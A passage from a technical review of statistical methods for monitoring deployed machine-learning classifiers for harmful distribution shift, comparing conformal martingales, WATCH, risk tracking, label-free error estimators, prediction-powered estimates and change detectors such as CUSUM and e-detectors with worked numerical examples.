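Prinster and colleagues also tested WATCH on damaged images, using the digits of MNIST-C and photographs from CIFAR-10. They treated severe damage as harmful, and mild damage mixed with clean images as benign. The table shows averages over 10 runs and all types of damage, with WATCH before the slash and the ordinary conformal martingale after it.

| Images | Unnecessary alarms | Missed alarms | Mean delay, in cases |
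|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 7.3 / 25.4 | 2.9 / 2.4 | 156 / 285 |
| Photographs, mild damage | 12.2 / 34.3 | 6.6 / 5.9 | 188 / 177 |
| Photographs, moderate damage | – | 3.8 / 4.6 | 164 / 175 |
| Photographs, severe damage | – | 0.9 / 1.2 | 130 / 170 |

WATCH cut unnecessary alarms by about two thirds but missed slightly more shifts on the digits and the mildly damaged photographs. The division into benign and harmful shifts is rough because it is based on the severity of the damage rather than a tolerance for error.

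In a separate test with brightened photographs, WATCH raised an alarm only under the strongest brightening, with 30% of the images clean. Under the weakest brightening, with more than half of the images clean, the ordinary martingale raised an alarm and WATCH did not. Under stronger brightening, with 40% clean, WATCH's wealth grew but stayed below the alarm level.

### Delays compared with risk tracking

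For concept shifts, Prinster and colleagues compared WATCH with the risk-tracking test of Podkopaev and Ramdas, which raises an alarm when a lower bound on the current risk exceeds an upper bound on the old risk. The risk was the share of prediction intervals that missed the true value. The shift came after 100 test cases, the tolerance was zero, and both tests allowed a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm. The table gives the mean delays from the latest revision of the paper.

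| Data | WATCH | Ordinary conformal martingale | Risk tracking | WATCH, change-detection version | Risk tracking, change-detection version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthcare costs | 116 | 115 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bike hire | 190 | 192 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductivity | 173 | 170 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

The change-detection versions consider every possible starting point for the change and guarantee only an average run length, in this case 20,000 cases.

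Under the stricter guarantee, WATCH raised alarms three to nearly five times as fast as risk tracking. It was no faster than the ordinary martingale, so the weights helped avoid needless alarms without speeding up necessary ones. The advantage over risk tracking mostly disappeared in the change-detection versions, and risk tracking was slightly faster on the bike data. Risk tracking took much longer to compute, though. When it starts a new test at every case, its running time grows with the square of the number of cases, while WATCH's grows linearly.

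### Why the two papers disagree

Podkopaev and Ramdas conclude that conformal martingales perform worse than risk tracking when a sharp shift comes early, while Prinster and colleagues found conformal martingales several times faster than risk tracking. The two papers used different data and neither tested the effect of the other's set-up, so any explanation for the disagreement is an inference. Differences in the size of the calibration set, the timing of the shift and the tolerance could matter.

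The timing can hardly be the reason. In both the warm-start stream and WATCH's delay experiment, the shift came after 100 cases.

The calibration set is a much better explanation. In the warm start, the bettor had only those 100 cases to compare the shifted cases with, and in the cold start it had none. Prinster and colleagues used a third of each dataset for calibration in their experiments on benign shifts. If they did the same in the delay experiment, the comparison sets started with about 5,800 to 11,000 cases.

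A rough calculation for the warm-start shift, in which the error rises from 12.7% to 26%, shows how much the number of unshifted cases matters. It assumes that a bettor uses the power ticket with κ = 0.75 from the moment of the shift and, for simplicity, that all wrong answers are equally strange. With 100 unshifted cases in the comparison set, the wealth typically rises to about 4 after some 80 shifted cases and then falls, because the shifted cases have made errors look normal. With 1,000 unshifted cases, the same martingale typically reaches 100 after about 130 shifted cases. The operator in the running example has 1,000 calibration cases, so they should expect something closer to the second result.

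Risk tracking was slow in WATCH's experiment, probably in part because of how its standard version handles the cases before the shift. The change-detection version uses the same yes-or-no losses and was nearly as fast as WATCH. It is therefore unlikely that the main reason is that risk tracking records only whether an interval missed, while the martingale uses the full rank of each residual. The tolerance does not explain the delay either, since Prinster and colleagues set it to zero, and a positive tolerance would have made risk tracking slower still. Part of the gap remains unexplained, because the 100 cases before the shift dilute the average only a little. If the miss rate jumps from 10% to 25%, the average is already 22.5% after 500 more cases.

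The tolerance affects what counts as success in each paper. Every shift in the delay experiment was a concept shift that the researchers regarded as harmful, so a faster alarm was always better. In the five streams, an alarm for a shift within the tolerance counted as a mistake.

Suppose the simulated classifier's error rises from 12.7% to 16%, which is benign under a tolerance of 5 points. By the same rough calculation, but with a smaller bet of κ = 0.93, a martingale with 1,000 calibration cases typically peaks at a wealth of about 3 and raises no alarm. With 10,000 calibration cases, it reaches 100 after roughly 1,900 shifted cases. A larger calibration set thus prevents missed harmful shifts but makes needless alarms more likely. Whether the operator gets an alarm depends on the size of the calibration set, which has nothing to do with harm. Podkopaev and Ramdas's objection therefore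 still stands, even though their simulations understate how quickly a martingale with a large calibration set can detect a shift.

### Where the weights fail

WATCH depends on how well a classifier estimates its density-ratio weights. In one simulation by Prinster and colleagues, logistic regression estimated the weights badly because it draws a straight line between old and new inputs, and no straight line could separate them. The prediction intervals became too wide and WATCH raised an alarm. With a neural network instead, WATCH adapted to the same shift without an alarm, so the first alarm reflected badly estimated weights rather than a problem with the model's predictions.

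Even a good classifier gives poor weights soon after a shift, because it has seen few new inputs. WATCH may therefore raise an alarm over a shift that it could have handled a few hundred cases later.

Better estimation cannot help with inputs that never occurred at calibration. If all the calibration patients were adults and children start to arrive, reweighting the adults' records cannot make them represent children. The classifier easily separates the two groups, so the calibration cases get tiny weights and each new case carries most of the total weight. Once a new case has at least 10% of the weight, a prediction set with a 90% target must include every possible label, so it always contains the true label but is useless.

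WATCH treats this as harm. It replaces the random number θ with 0, which lowers the p-value and triggers the alarm sooner. The replacement deliberately breaks the uniformity that the limit on false alarms depends on.

The classifier's error can rise without WATCH raising an alarm. In the example of groups A and B, suppose the input martingale does detect the growth of group B this time. If the weights are accurate, the p-values are uniform again and the main martingale raises no alarm. But if the operator has kept the old confidence threshold, 30% of the classifier's answers are now wrong. Prinster and colleagues avoid this by applying the same weights to the prediction intervals. The operator would likewise have to reset the threshold using the weighted calibration cases, or monitor the error rate separately.

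Separate monitoring is also useful when the model adapts. In *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025) study models that keep updating themselves on unlabelled data. These updates can prolong a model's useful life, but its performance may still fall so far that the operator should take it offline and retrain it. They therefore combine the adaptation with a test that tracks the model's risk.

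### Choosing a test

*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, 2025) proposes treating a change in the data and a loss of performance as separate testing problems. For the running example, this suggests basing the decision to stop or recalibrate on a test of the error rate, and using the other tests as early warnings or to look for causes. If the operator runs several tests, their permitted false-alarm probabilities add up.

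| Operator's question | Suitable test | Data needed after deployment | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have the inputs changed? | Conformal martingale with an input score | Inputs only | Raises alarms over harmless changes and misses a concept shift that leaves the inputs alone |
| Do labelled cases still resemble the calibration set? | Conformal martingale with an error-based score, as in Vovk and colleagues | Labels | Has no tolerance, and its evidence fades as shifted cases join the comparison set |
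| Has anything changed that reweighting cannot correct? | WATCH, from Prinster and colleagues | Inputs and labels | Depends on the estimated weights and may name the wrong cause |
| Has the average error risen by more than the tolerance? | Risk tracking, from Podkopaev and Ramdas | Labels, plus a separate labelled sample from before deployment | Reacts slowly to a change after a long quiet period |
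| Has the error exceeded a fixed limit at any step? | Betting on the risk, from Timans and colleagues | Labels | Does not check whether the error has risen since calibration |

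## Monitoring when labels are late, few or missing

Checking whether the classifier's answers are still right requires true labels, which take time and money to get. Suppose the operator labels one answer in 20, chosen at random. A test that needs 100 labels to detect a rise in error then raises its alarm after about 2,000 answers. If the error rate has jumped from 10% to 30%, the classifier gives about 400 extra wrong answers in the meantime.

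Slow labels delay the alarm further. At 200 labelled answers a day, collecting those 2,000 answers takes ten days. If each label also takes 30 days to arrive, the alarm comes on day 40, after about 1,600 extra wrong answers. Labelling every answer would cut the ten days to half a day, but it would not shorten the 30-day wait for each label.

### Labelling more when something looks wrong

An operator can save time by labelling few cases in quiet periods and many in suspicious ones. Cao (2026), in *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring*, proves a limit on how much this helps. Let b be the share of cases that the operator labels while nothing is wrong, A the alarm threshold, and h the average amount that each label adds to the logarithm of the evidence after the change. If only earlier labels determine when to label next, the worst-case delay is at least about

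log A / h + 1/b.

The term log A / h is the delay if the operator labels every case. The term 1/b is the wait for the next label when the change comes just after the previous label. The two delays add rather than multiply because the budget b applies only while the data are safe. After a suspicious label, the operator may label every case.

In the running example, suppose the limit is 15% and the error jumps to 30%, which makes h about 0.072. With A at one million, as in Cao's census experiments, the test needs about 190 labels. At a fixed rate of one label per 20 answers, that takes about 3,800 answers, while the theoretical minimum for a flexible rate is about 210 answers. It is not known whether any rule can reach this minimum. In Cao's simulations, the extra delay of one family of practical rules was 33 to 39 times 1/b.

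The inputs are available even without labels, so they can also guide the labelling. Like Timans and colleagues, Cao tests whether the risk stays below a fixed limit at every step. A change in the inputs therefore never justifies an alarm, but it can trigger intensive labelling, and the alarm then depends only on the labels.

Cao tested this on US census data with a model trained on Californians to predict income. The average inputs in Washington, DC and South Dakota differ from California's by similar amounts, but the model makes fewer errors in DC than in California (14.9% versus 17.1%) and far more in South Dakota (27.8%). With a budget of one label per 500 cases, the input trigger detected harmful shifts after about 1,200 to 2,200 cases on average. The fastest of three label-only rules took 12 to 13 times as long.

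The input trigger fails when the error rises but the inputs stay the same. In a second task, on travel times, it raised no alarm in any of 500 such runs of 200,000 cases each. A hybrid that also responds to earlier labels missed the rise in 49 of them. The input trigger also requests many labels when a shift is harmless. After the move to DC, it requested more than 99.7% of all labels.

### When late labels mislead

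*Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) proves that a betting test keeps its anytime-valid guarantee when labels are late, as long as the delay is independent of the outcomes. The test uses labels in the order they arrive and fixes each bet before the next batch arrives.

How late a label arrives often depends on the outcome. Suppose 10% of answers are wrong, and customers report a wrong answer within two days, but nobody confirms a right answer for 30 days. After ten days at 200 answers a day, the operator has about 160 labels, and all of them are errors. A test on these labels would raise an alarm even though the error rate is still 10%.

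The simplest remedy is to test only answers that are at least 30 days old, when both kinds of label have arrived. The operator must also choose which cases to label without using outcomes that have not yet entered the test. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* states this condition for its own risk bounds. Outcomes measured over overlapping periods may also depend on one another, which is a separate threat to the guarantee.

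### Estimating errors without labels

If no labels arrive, the operator can only estimate the errors from the inputs. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) does this with an error estimator, a second model that predicts the first model's error on a given input. Predicting the error can be easier than the original task. In one of the paper's examples, a classifier of celebrity photographs does badly on men with blond hair, so the estimator mainly has to recognise those photographs.

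The obvious plan is to put the estimated errors into the risk-tracking test of Podkopaev and Ramdas as if they were real. But this plug-in method needs estimates that are right on average, and nobody can check that after a shift without labels. Amoukou and colleagues need only an estimator that ranks most large errors above most small ones:

1. They train the estimator on half of the labelled calibration data.
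2. On the other half, they choose a cut-off and flag every case whose estimated error is above it. The cut-off should catch as many high-error cases as possible while keeping low-error cases below 20% of those flagged. If the loss can take many values, the same search also decides which true errors count as high.
3. After deployment, they track the share of cases that the estimator flags.

Suppose the second half contains 1,000 of the classifier's answers, of which 100 are wrong. The estimator flags 80 answers, 64 of them wrong and 16 right. In any later period,

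share wrong ≥ share flagged and wrong = share flagged − share flagged but right.

The operator can count the flagged answers but cannot tell how many of them are right. The guarantee therefore assumes that the share of all answers that are flagged but right, averaged over the deployment so far, is no higher than it was at calibration, here 1.6%. Under this assumption, if the flagged share rises from 8% to 20%, at least 18.4% of answers are wrong, before allowing for sampling error.

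A cautious version of the test compares this minimum with the full calibration error of 10% plus the tolerance. It has little power, because the 36 errors that the estimator missed count towards the 10% but not towards the minimum. The main experiments use a more sensitive version, which compares the minimum with 6.4%, the share that was flagged and wrong. An alarm from this version does not necessarily mean that the total error has risen. With no tolerance, the test can raise an alarm if flagged errors rise from 6.4% to 10% while unflagged errors fall from 3.6% to zero, which leaves the total at 10%.

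Amoukou and colleagues checked the assumption on shifts for which they had labels, and it held for only about half of them. For the others, the excess was often below one percentage point. Subtracting the excess from the minimum would restore the guarantee, but without labels the operator does not know how large the excess is.

### How well the estimated errors work

The researchers created shifts by removing part of the training data, such as most cases with a high value of one feature, and gradually bringing those cases back after deployment. They used four datasets, on house prices, bike hire, credit and health. In another experiment, on census data, they trained an income model for each US state on data from 2014 and ran it on the other states in 2014–2018. The tolerance was zero throughout. In the table, power is the share of harmful shifts that led to an alarm, and the false discovery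 proportion is the share of alarms that were false.

| Data | Test | Power | False discovery proportion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four datasets, artificial shifts | Flagged share | 0.83 | 0.11 |
| Four datasets, artificial shifts | Plug-in mean | 0.67 | 0.41 |
| Census, natural shifts | Flagged share | 0.48 | 0.019 |
| Census, natural shifts | Plug-in mean | 0.01 | 0.19 |

The error estimators explained only 10% to 26% of the variation in the errors on the four datasets, so the results support the idea that a rough ranking is enough. However, the two tests are not quite comparable, because Amoukou and colleagues judged each one against a version of itself that used the true errors. By that standard, 2,971 of the 7,273 shifts were harmful for the test that tracks the flagged share, but only 1,218 were for the test that tracks the mean.

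The census results are probably a better guide to natural shifts. Nearly all the alarms based on the flagged share were correct, but just over half of the harmful shifts set off no alarm.

### A shift that no label-free test can detect

Since the flagged share depends only on the inputs, a harmful shift can leave it unchanged. Suppose a fifth of the classifier's answers concern children, and 5% of those answers are wrong. If a new strain raises that error rate to 50% without changing what the children's records look like, the overall error rises from 10% to 19%.

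The estimator flags the same kinds of record as before, so the flagged share stays at 8% and the calculated minimum stays at 6.4%. The strain therefore doesn't change the chance of an alarm. The assumption still holds, because no more of the flagged answers are right than before, but it protects only against false alarms. The chance of an alarm is also unchanged for every other test that uses only the inputs and the model's outputs, since the strain changes neither.

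*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) demonstrates this with 590,540 online transactions. Fraud labels can take months to arrive, so the paper combines proxies for them, namely changes in the model's inputs, scores and uncertainty, into a single index. Adding noise to the inputs moved the index in all five 30-day windows, whether or not the labels also changed. Relabelling more and more frauds as legitimate without changing the inputs did not move it in any window, even when the fraud rate had fallen to 0.2%.

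The five detections out of five are weaker evidence for the index than they seem. In the first window, the index reacted to noise that did not hurt the model. The model's F1 score, which combines the share of frauds it catches with the share of its fraud warnings that are right, was 0.179 with noise and 0.178 without. Solozobov also counted a detection whenever the index differed enough from its value on the same window without drift, a comparison that no operator can make. The index uses fixed thresholds rather than a sequential test, so it gives no limit on false alarms.

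Solozobov describes other proxies that might reveal a concept shift, such as customer complaints and how often reviewers override the model, but does not test them.

### Models that adapt as they run

Test-time adaptation makes label-free monitoring harder because the model changes along with the data. Schirmer and colleagues track the running risk, in which each loss comes from the version of the model that handled that case. They use the model's uncertainty, one minus its highest class probability, as a proxy for the loss and flag every case whose uncertainty is above a cut-off.

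A fixed cut-off would soon become unreliable because TENT, a common adaptation method, updates the model to make its predictions more confident. Fewer cases would then exceed the cut-off, even if errors were just as common. After each update, Schirmer and colleagues therefore run the new version on the labelled calibration cases and choose the cut-off that best separates errors from correct answers.

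Their assumption is also weaker than that of Amoukou and colleagues. Averaged over time, it requires

flagged but right now ≤ flagged but right at calibration + unflagged but wrong now.

Errors that the proxy misses can therefore offset extra false flags. In the example above, if 3.6% of answers are still wrong but unflagged, the share that are flagged but right can rise from 1.6% to 5.2% before the calculated minimum exceeds the true error.

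The researchers tested several adaptation methods with a tolerance of 5 percentage points. On photographs with severe noise, the alarm went off in fewer than 25 steps for every method. It did not go off on undamaged photographs, or on satellite images whose error rose but stayed within the tolerance.

The monitor also raised an alarm shortly after TENT, run with a learning rate far too high, made the model assign every photograph to the same class. Choosing the cut-off again after each update probably helped. A collapsed model is also wrong on nearly all the calibration photographs, so the best cut-off flags almost everything.

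Uncertainty worked badly as a proxy with methods that adapt only the model's last layer, because at first it hardly varied between cases. The distance between a photograph's features and those typical of the nearest class worked better. Checking whether the assumption holds still requires labels, and this monitor would also miss a concept shift that doesn't change the inputs.

### A few true labels and many synthetic ones

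With even a few true labels, the operator no longer needs such assumptions. Zhang and colleagues combine them with synthetic labels, which an auxiliary model produces for the unlabelled cases. At each step, their prediction-powered estimate of the risk is

η × (average synthetic loss on unlabelled cases) + (average true loss on labelled cases) − η × (average synthetic loss on labelled cases).

The synthetic loss is the loss the monitored model would have if the auxiliary model's label were correct. The weight η controls how much the estimate relies on synthetic labels, and at η = 0 it uses only true labels.

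Suppose the classifier's true error is 20%. The auxiliary model makes some of the same mistakes, so the synthetic error on the unlabelled cases is only 14%. The labelled cases happen to be harder than usual, with a true error of 23% and a synthetic error of 17%. With η = 1, the estimate is 14 + 23 − 17 = 20%.

The estimate will not always be exact, but it is right on average. The labelled and unlabelled cases come from the same process, so the two synthetic averages have the same expected value. They therefore cancel on average and leave the true risk, however bad the auxiliary model is. This argument requires η to be fixed before the step's data arrive, so Zhang and colleagues choose it from the previous 60 steps. They then use these estimates in the same kind of running-risk bound as before, and the limit on false alarms still holds.

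This method can detect the new strain in children because the true losses on the labelled children rise, even if the synthetic losses stay the same.

The benefit depends on the correlation ρ between the true and synthetic losses. With n labelled and N unlabelled cases per step, it follows from their formulas that the best η multiplies the variance of the estimate by

1 − ρ² / (1 + n/N).

Zhang and colleagues used one labelled and 15 unlabelled cases per step. At that ratio, a correlation of 0.8 removes 60% of the variance, which is like having 2.5 times as many labels, while a correlation of 0.3 removes only 8%.

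Part of this gain is lost again, because each step's estimate can now lie anywhere between −η and 1 + η instead of between 0 and 1, and the confidence bound has to allow for the wider range. This may be why the improvements in the experiments were modest:

| Monitored model | Source of synthetic labels | Running risk passes the limit | Alarm with true labels only | Alarm with both kinds of label |
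|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier, increasing noise | Larger image classifier | Step 600 | About step 800 | About step 760 |
| Language model, harder questions from step 200 | Another language model | Step 280 | About step 530 | About step 500 |

The monitor therefore saved 30 to 40 true labels per alarm. These experiments allowed a false-alarm probability of 25%, compared with 5% in the running example. On the photographs, the label-free method of Schirmer and colleagues raised no alarm before the stream ended.

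A better auxiliary model makes the alarm come earlier. For the language model, the alarm came at step 509 on average when a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, supplied the synthetic labels, and at step 450 when GPT-4.1 did. When the auxiliary model was inaccurate, the monitor with a fixed η could be slower than one using only true labels, but with the adaptive η it was about as fast.

The monitored model can supply its own synthetic labels if the loss takes the model's confidence into account. Zhang and colleagues tried this on a radio receiver whose estimate of the signal path goes out of date as a phone user moves. The phone regularly sends pilot symbols that the receiver knows in advance. These serve as true labels, and the receiver's decoded data serve as synthetic ones. Again, using both kinds of label raised the alarm earlier on average than using true labels alone.

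If true labels arrive only every few steps, Zhang and colleagues use the label-free bound of Schirmer and colleagues for the steps without labels. Those steps again require the assumption about false flags.

### Which cases to label

The two synthetic averages cancel only if the labelled cases are a random sample of the cases the claim covers. In the running example, the claim covers the cases the classifier answers, but the easiest labels to get come from the cases it passes to a person.

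Suppose the classifier answers 700 of 1,000 cases and gets 10% of those wrong. It passes on the other 300, where its best guess would have been wrong 40% of the time. An operator who labels only the passed cases and treats them as typical would conclude that the error rate is 40%. More dangerously, the operator could miss a harmful shift. If a new strain affects cases on which the classifier is confident, the error rate among its answers can triple to 30% while the rate for passed cases stays at 40%.

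Synthetic labels do not solve this problem. Suppose the auxiliary model estimates the error rate at 8% among the answers and 30% among the passed cases. The estimate with η = 1 is then 8 + 40 − 30 = 18%, nearly twice the true 10%, because the correction is computed on the passed cases but applied to the answers. The same problem affects medical diagnostic tests when only some patients have their disease status confirmed. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces the study of this "verification bias" to 1983.

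The operator therefore has to check some confident answers as well. In *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026) send every low-confidence case to a person and spot-check each of the others with a fixed probability. They weight each error they find by one over the probability of checking it. A 5% spot check labels about 35 of the 700 answers. If four are wrong, each counts as 20, which gives an estimate of 80 wrong answers, or 11.4%.

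Here a plain average of the 35 labels gives the same result. The weights matter when the probabilities differ, for example if the operator checks 20% of the answers just above the confidence threshold and 5% of the rest. Any probability above zero works if the operator sets it without knowing whether the answer is right, but small probabilities make the estimate noisy because a single error can count as 20 or more errors.

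When suspicious periods get more labels, a test of the running average risk needs weights to keep those periods from counting too much. Cao's test doesn't need weights because its null hypothesis limits the risk at every step, so the bettor can concentrate its bets on any period.

Random checks can also show whether a proxy still works. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a review of monitoring practice, recommends checking a sample of flagged and unflagged cases against labels that arrive later. For the error estimator, labels on flagged answers would show whether false flags have become more common since calibration, and labels on unflagged answers would reveal errors it misses, including those caused by the new strain.

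## Setting the alarm threshold: false alarms against detection delay

All of these tests raise an alarm when the evidence reaches a threshold the operator has chosen. A higher threshold means fewer false alarms but a longer detection delay, the number of observations between a change and the alarm. The operator must also choose what kind of limit to set on false alarms, and after a long quiet period this choice matters more than the threshold.

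### Two limits on false alarms

A lifetime limit, such as the one from Ville's inequality, caps the probability of ever raising a false alarm. A run-length limit instead requires the average run length, which is the expected number of observations before a false alarm when nothing has changed, to be at least some value such as 10,000. This limits how often false alarms occur, but a monitor with a finite average run length is certain to raise one eventually if nothing ever changes.

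The lifetime limit sounds better, but a single martingale has to win back its losses from the quiet period before it can raise an alarm. For the Simple Jumper, Vovk and colleagues put these losses at about 0.00172 in the base-10 logarithm of the wealth per observation. To reach 100 after n quiet observations, the wealth therefore has to grow by a factor of about

100 × 10^(0.00172n).

This is about 5,200 after 1,000 observations and 1.6 × 10¹⁹ after 10,000. The false-alarm limit still holds, but the alarm has become very hard to trigger for any reason.

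The bettor loses money even faster with the ticket from the first betting game, which pays 2 for a wrong answer and 8/9 for a right one. While 10% of answers are wrong, the natural logarithm of the bettor's wealth falls by an average of 0.0367 per answer. At an error rate of 20%, it rises by an average of 0.0444. If the error rate jumps to 20% after 10,000 answers at 10%, the bettor's wealth would take about 8,400 more answers to reach an alarm threshold of 100.

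### A new bettor before every case

The remedy is to add a new bettor with 1 unit before every case. The bettor who starts just before the change has no earlier losses to recover. The two classical versions are CUSUM, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, and the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure from the 1960s. CUSUM tracks the wealth of the richest bettor, and Shiryaev–Roberts tracks the bettors' total wealth.

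Both work with any test martingale M that never falls to zero. Let L(n) = M(n)/M(n − 1) be the factor by which bet number n multiplies the wealth. The CUSUM statistic C and the Shiryaev–Roberts statistic R start at 0, and after each case they become

C(n) = L(n) × max(C(n − 1), 1),

R(n) = L(n) × (R(n − 1) + 1).

The table applies them to eight answers with the same ticket.

| Answer | Single bettor | CUSUM | Shiryaev–Roberts |
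|---|---|---|---|
| 1, right | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| 2, right | 0.79 | 0.89 | 1.68 |
| 3, right | 0.70 | 0.89 | 2.38 |
| 4, right | 0.62 | 0.89 | 3.01 |
| 5, wrong | 1.25 | 2.00 | 8.01 |
| 6, wrong | 2.50 | 4.00 | 18.02 |
| 7, right | 2.22 | 3.56 | 16.91 |
| 8, wrong | 4.44 | 7.11 | 35.82 |

By the fifth answer, CUSUM has discarded the loss from the first four, but the single bettor still carries it. After 1,000 quiet answers, the single bettor would typically have about 10⁻¹⁶ units, but CUSUM would still respond to the next wrong answers much as it does here.

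Using these recursions is safer than dividing stored values of M. When Vovk and colleagues computed the Shiryaev–Roberts statistic by division, the calculation failed shortly before the 200,000th observation because M had become too small for the computer to represent.

### Why the average run length is at least c

When nothing has changed, R(n) equals n on average, since n units have entered the game and all the bets are fair. Suppose the operator stops at the first alarm, or after case N if no alarm has come by then. The average total wealth on stopping equals the average number of units that have entered, which is the average number of cases so far. In runs with an alarm, the total is at least c. Therefore

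c × P(false alarm within N cases) ≤ average number of cases until stopping ≤ N.

If a false alarm is certain eventually, the probability on the left approaches 1 as N grows, so the average run length is at least c. Otherwise, the average run length is infinite. The richest bettor never has more than all the bettors combined, so CUSUM with the same c never raises an alarm earlier, and its average run length is also at least c.

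The inequality also limits early false alarms. With c = 10,000, the chance of a false alarm within the first 100 cases is at most 1%. A guarantee about the average run length alone would not ensure this. For example, a monitor could raise a false alarm before the first case in half of all deployments and after 20,000 cases in the other half, and its average run length would still be 10,000.

Ramdas (2026), in *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control*, gives a more realistic example, a control chart whose alarm level starts low. It catches a change at the first observation more often than any rule that satisfies the inequality above, but its worst delay later on is longer. *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* (2026) also considers the average too weak by itself and adds a limit on the probability of a false alarm by each fixed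 time.

Even with the inequality, the time of the next false alarm is unpredictable. Vovk and colleagues ran the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure 100,000 times on unshifted data, using the Simple Jumper and c = 1,000,000. The average run length was 1.125 million cases, slightly above c because the evidence overshoots the threshold. But the median was only 781,000, and a quarter of the false alarms came within 320,000 cases.

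A threshold of c can be far too cautious for CUSUM. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) shows this with a bettor who never bets. The Shiryaev–Roberts statistic then equals the number of cases so far, so it reaches c at case c, while CUSUM stays at 1. In simulations by Vovk and colleagues, CUSUM with a threshold of 400,000 raised a false alarm within a million cases in only 0.82% of runs. This suggests an average run length of over 100 million cases, about 300 times the guaranteed value.

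An operator can exploit this gap by setting the threshold through simulation. With independent, uniform p-values this works for any data, because the simulation needs only random numbers. Simulation can also limit the chance of a false alarm over a planned lifespan, for example to 1% within a million cases. Vovk and colleagues achieved such a limit with an alarm level of 4n after n cases. For the Simple Jumper, this rule is harder to trigger than a single martingale's alarm at 100 during roughly the first 900 quiet cases, and easier afterwards. If the operator cannot simulate pre-change data, Shin and colleagues recommend Shiryaev–Roberts, since it is never slower than CUSUM at the same threshold.

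### E-detectors and backward confidence sequences

The proof above requires only that, when nothing has changed, the average evidence at the time the operator stops is at most the average number of cases seen by then, whatever the stopping rule. Shin and colleagues call any nonnegative process with this property an e-detector. They build one by starting a new e-process at every case and taking either the sum or the maximum of their values. This extends CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts to broad hypotheses, such as "the error rate is at most 15%", without requiring a model of the data.

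Their example follows the winning margins of the Cleveland Cavaliers basketball team from 2010 to 2018. They tested the hypothesis that the team lost by at least one point on average, and set the average run length to at least 1,000 games, more than ten regular seasons. The alarm came during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James rejoined the team.

Suppose an alarm rule's chance of a false alarm by any stopping time is at most the expected stopping time divided by c. Ramdas proves that the rule must then be equivalent to raising an alarm when some e-detector reaches the threshold c, so e-detectors are the most general tool of this kind.

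Podkopaev and Ramdas suggest similarly turning a risk test into a change detector by starting a new test at every case and raising the alarm as soon as any test rejects. If each test has a lifetime false-alarm probability of at most δ, a 1971 result by the statistician Gary Lorden gives an average run length of at least 1/δ. Setting δ to 1/10,000 therefore gives an average run length of at least 10,000 cases.

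*Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (Shekhar and Ramdas, 2023) compares two estimates of the same quantity. A forward confidence sequence starts at the first case and moves forward in time, and a backward one starts at the latest case and moves back. When nothing has changed, both should contain the true value, so the alarm goes off when they no longer overlap. To detect harmful shifts, the operator needs only an upper bound on the error from the forward sequence and a lower bound from the backward one. This version has no tolerance for small increases in error.

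The forward sequence has a probability of at most α of ever failing. The operator calculates a new backward sequence after every case, and the same limit applies to each one. The chance of a false alarm within n cases is therefore at most (n + 1) × α, and Shekhar and Ramdas prove that the average run length before a false alarm is at least 1/(2α) − 3/2. If the old error rate is known, their bound on the average delay does not depend on when the change comes. Otherwise, there must be enough cases before the change to estimate the old rate.

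An alarm can also use the forward sequence alone, going off when an interval no longer overlaps an earlier one. The probability of ever raising a false alarm is then at most α, but the detection delay grows roughly with the square root of the time before the shift.

### Keeping a lifetime limit with smaller stakes

Restarts can also come with a lifetime limit on false alarms if the stakes of all current and future bettors add up to at most 1. PITMonitor's stakes of 1/(j(j + 1)) meet this condition. The restarting martingale in the Python package by Hennhöfer and colleagues has the same kind of guarantee, and the package also offers CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts alarms.

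With PITMonitor's stakes, the bettor who starts at case 10,000 has about one hundred-millionth of a unit. At a growth rate of 0.0444, growing this to one unit takes about 415 answers, and growing from 1 to 100 takes another 104. A single martingale would need 8,400 answers in all. Saha and Ramdas (2026), in *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection*, use stakes that shrink more slowly, in proportion to 1/(j × (1 + ln j)²), which would reduce the 415 to about 324.

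They also point out a problem with lifetime limits when the new data would count as unchanged if the stream had always looked that way, as in exchangeability tests. A stream that is all red wine from the start is exchangeable, so a monitor with a 1% lifetime limit must raise no alarm on at least 99% of such streams. If every red wine could also have occurred among the whites, however rarely, the monitor must also have some chance of never raising an alarm on a stream that switches from white to red. The average delay is then infinite, so Saha and Ramdas instead give a delay that holds with high probability. A test of a fixed error limit avoids the problem, because an error rate above the limit always violates the hypothesis.

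| Method | Limit on false alarms | Delay after a long quiet period |
|---|---|---|
| Single test martingale, threshold c | Chance of ever raising one at most 1/c | Can grow in proportion to the quiet period |
| Forward confidence sequence alone | Chance of ever raising one at most α | Grows roughly with its square root |
| Restarts with stakes adding up to 1, threshold c | Chance of ever raising one at most 1/c | Grows with its logarithm |
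| CUSUM, Shiryaev–Roberts and other e-detectors, threshold c | Average run length at least c | Need not grow |
| Forward and backward confidence sequences | Average run length at least 1/(2α) − 3/2 | Need not grow |

### How long an alarm takes

Let g be the average growth in the natural logarithm of the wealth per observation after the change. A bettor who starts with 1 unit at the change has a log wealth of about g × n after n observations. The alarm goes off when this reaches ln(c), so

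delay ≈ ln(c)/g.

If the true error rate is now q and the bettor tests a rate of p, the best ticket is again the likelihood ratio, and its growth rate is

g = q × ln(q/p) + (1 − q) × ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

The table shows the delay for c = 100 with both rates known. The three rates tested are the old error rate, the old rate plus the tolerance, and the alarm line with the margin for 1,000 source labels.

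| Error rate tested | Answers until the alarm, error now 20% | Answers until the alarm, error now 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 104 | 30 |
| 15% | 510 | 64 |
| 17.5% | 2,200 | 99 |

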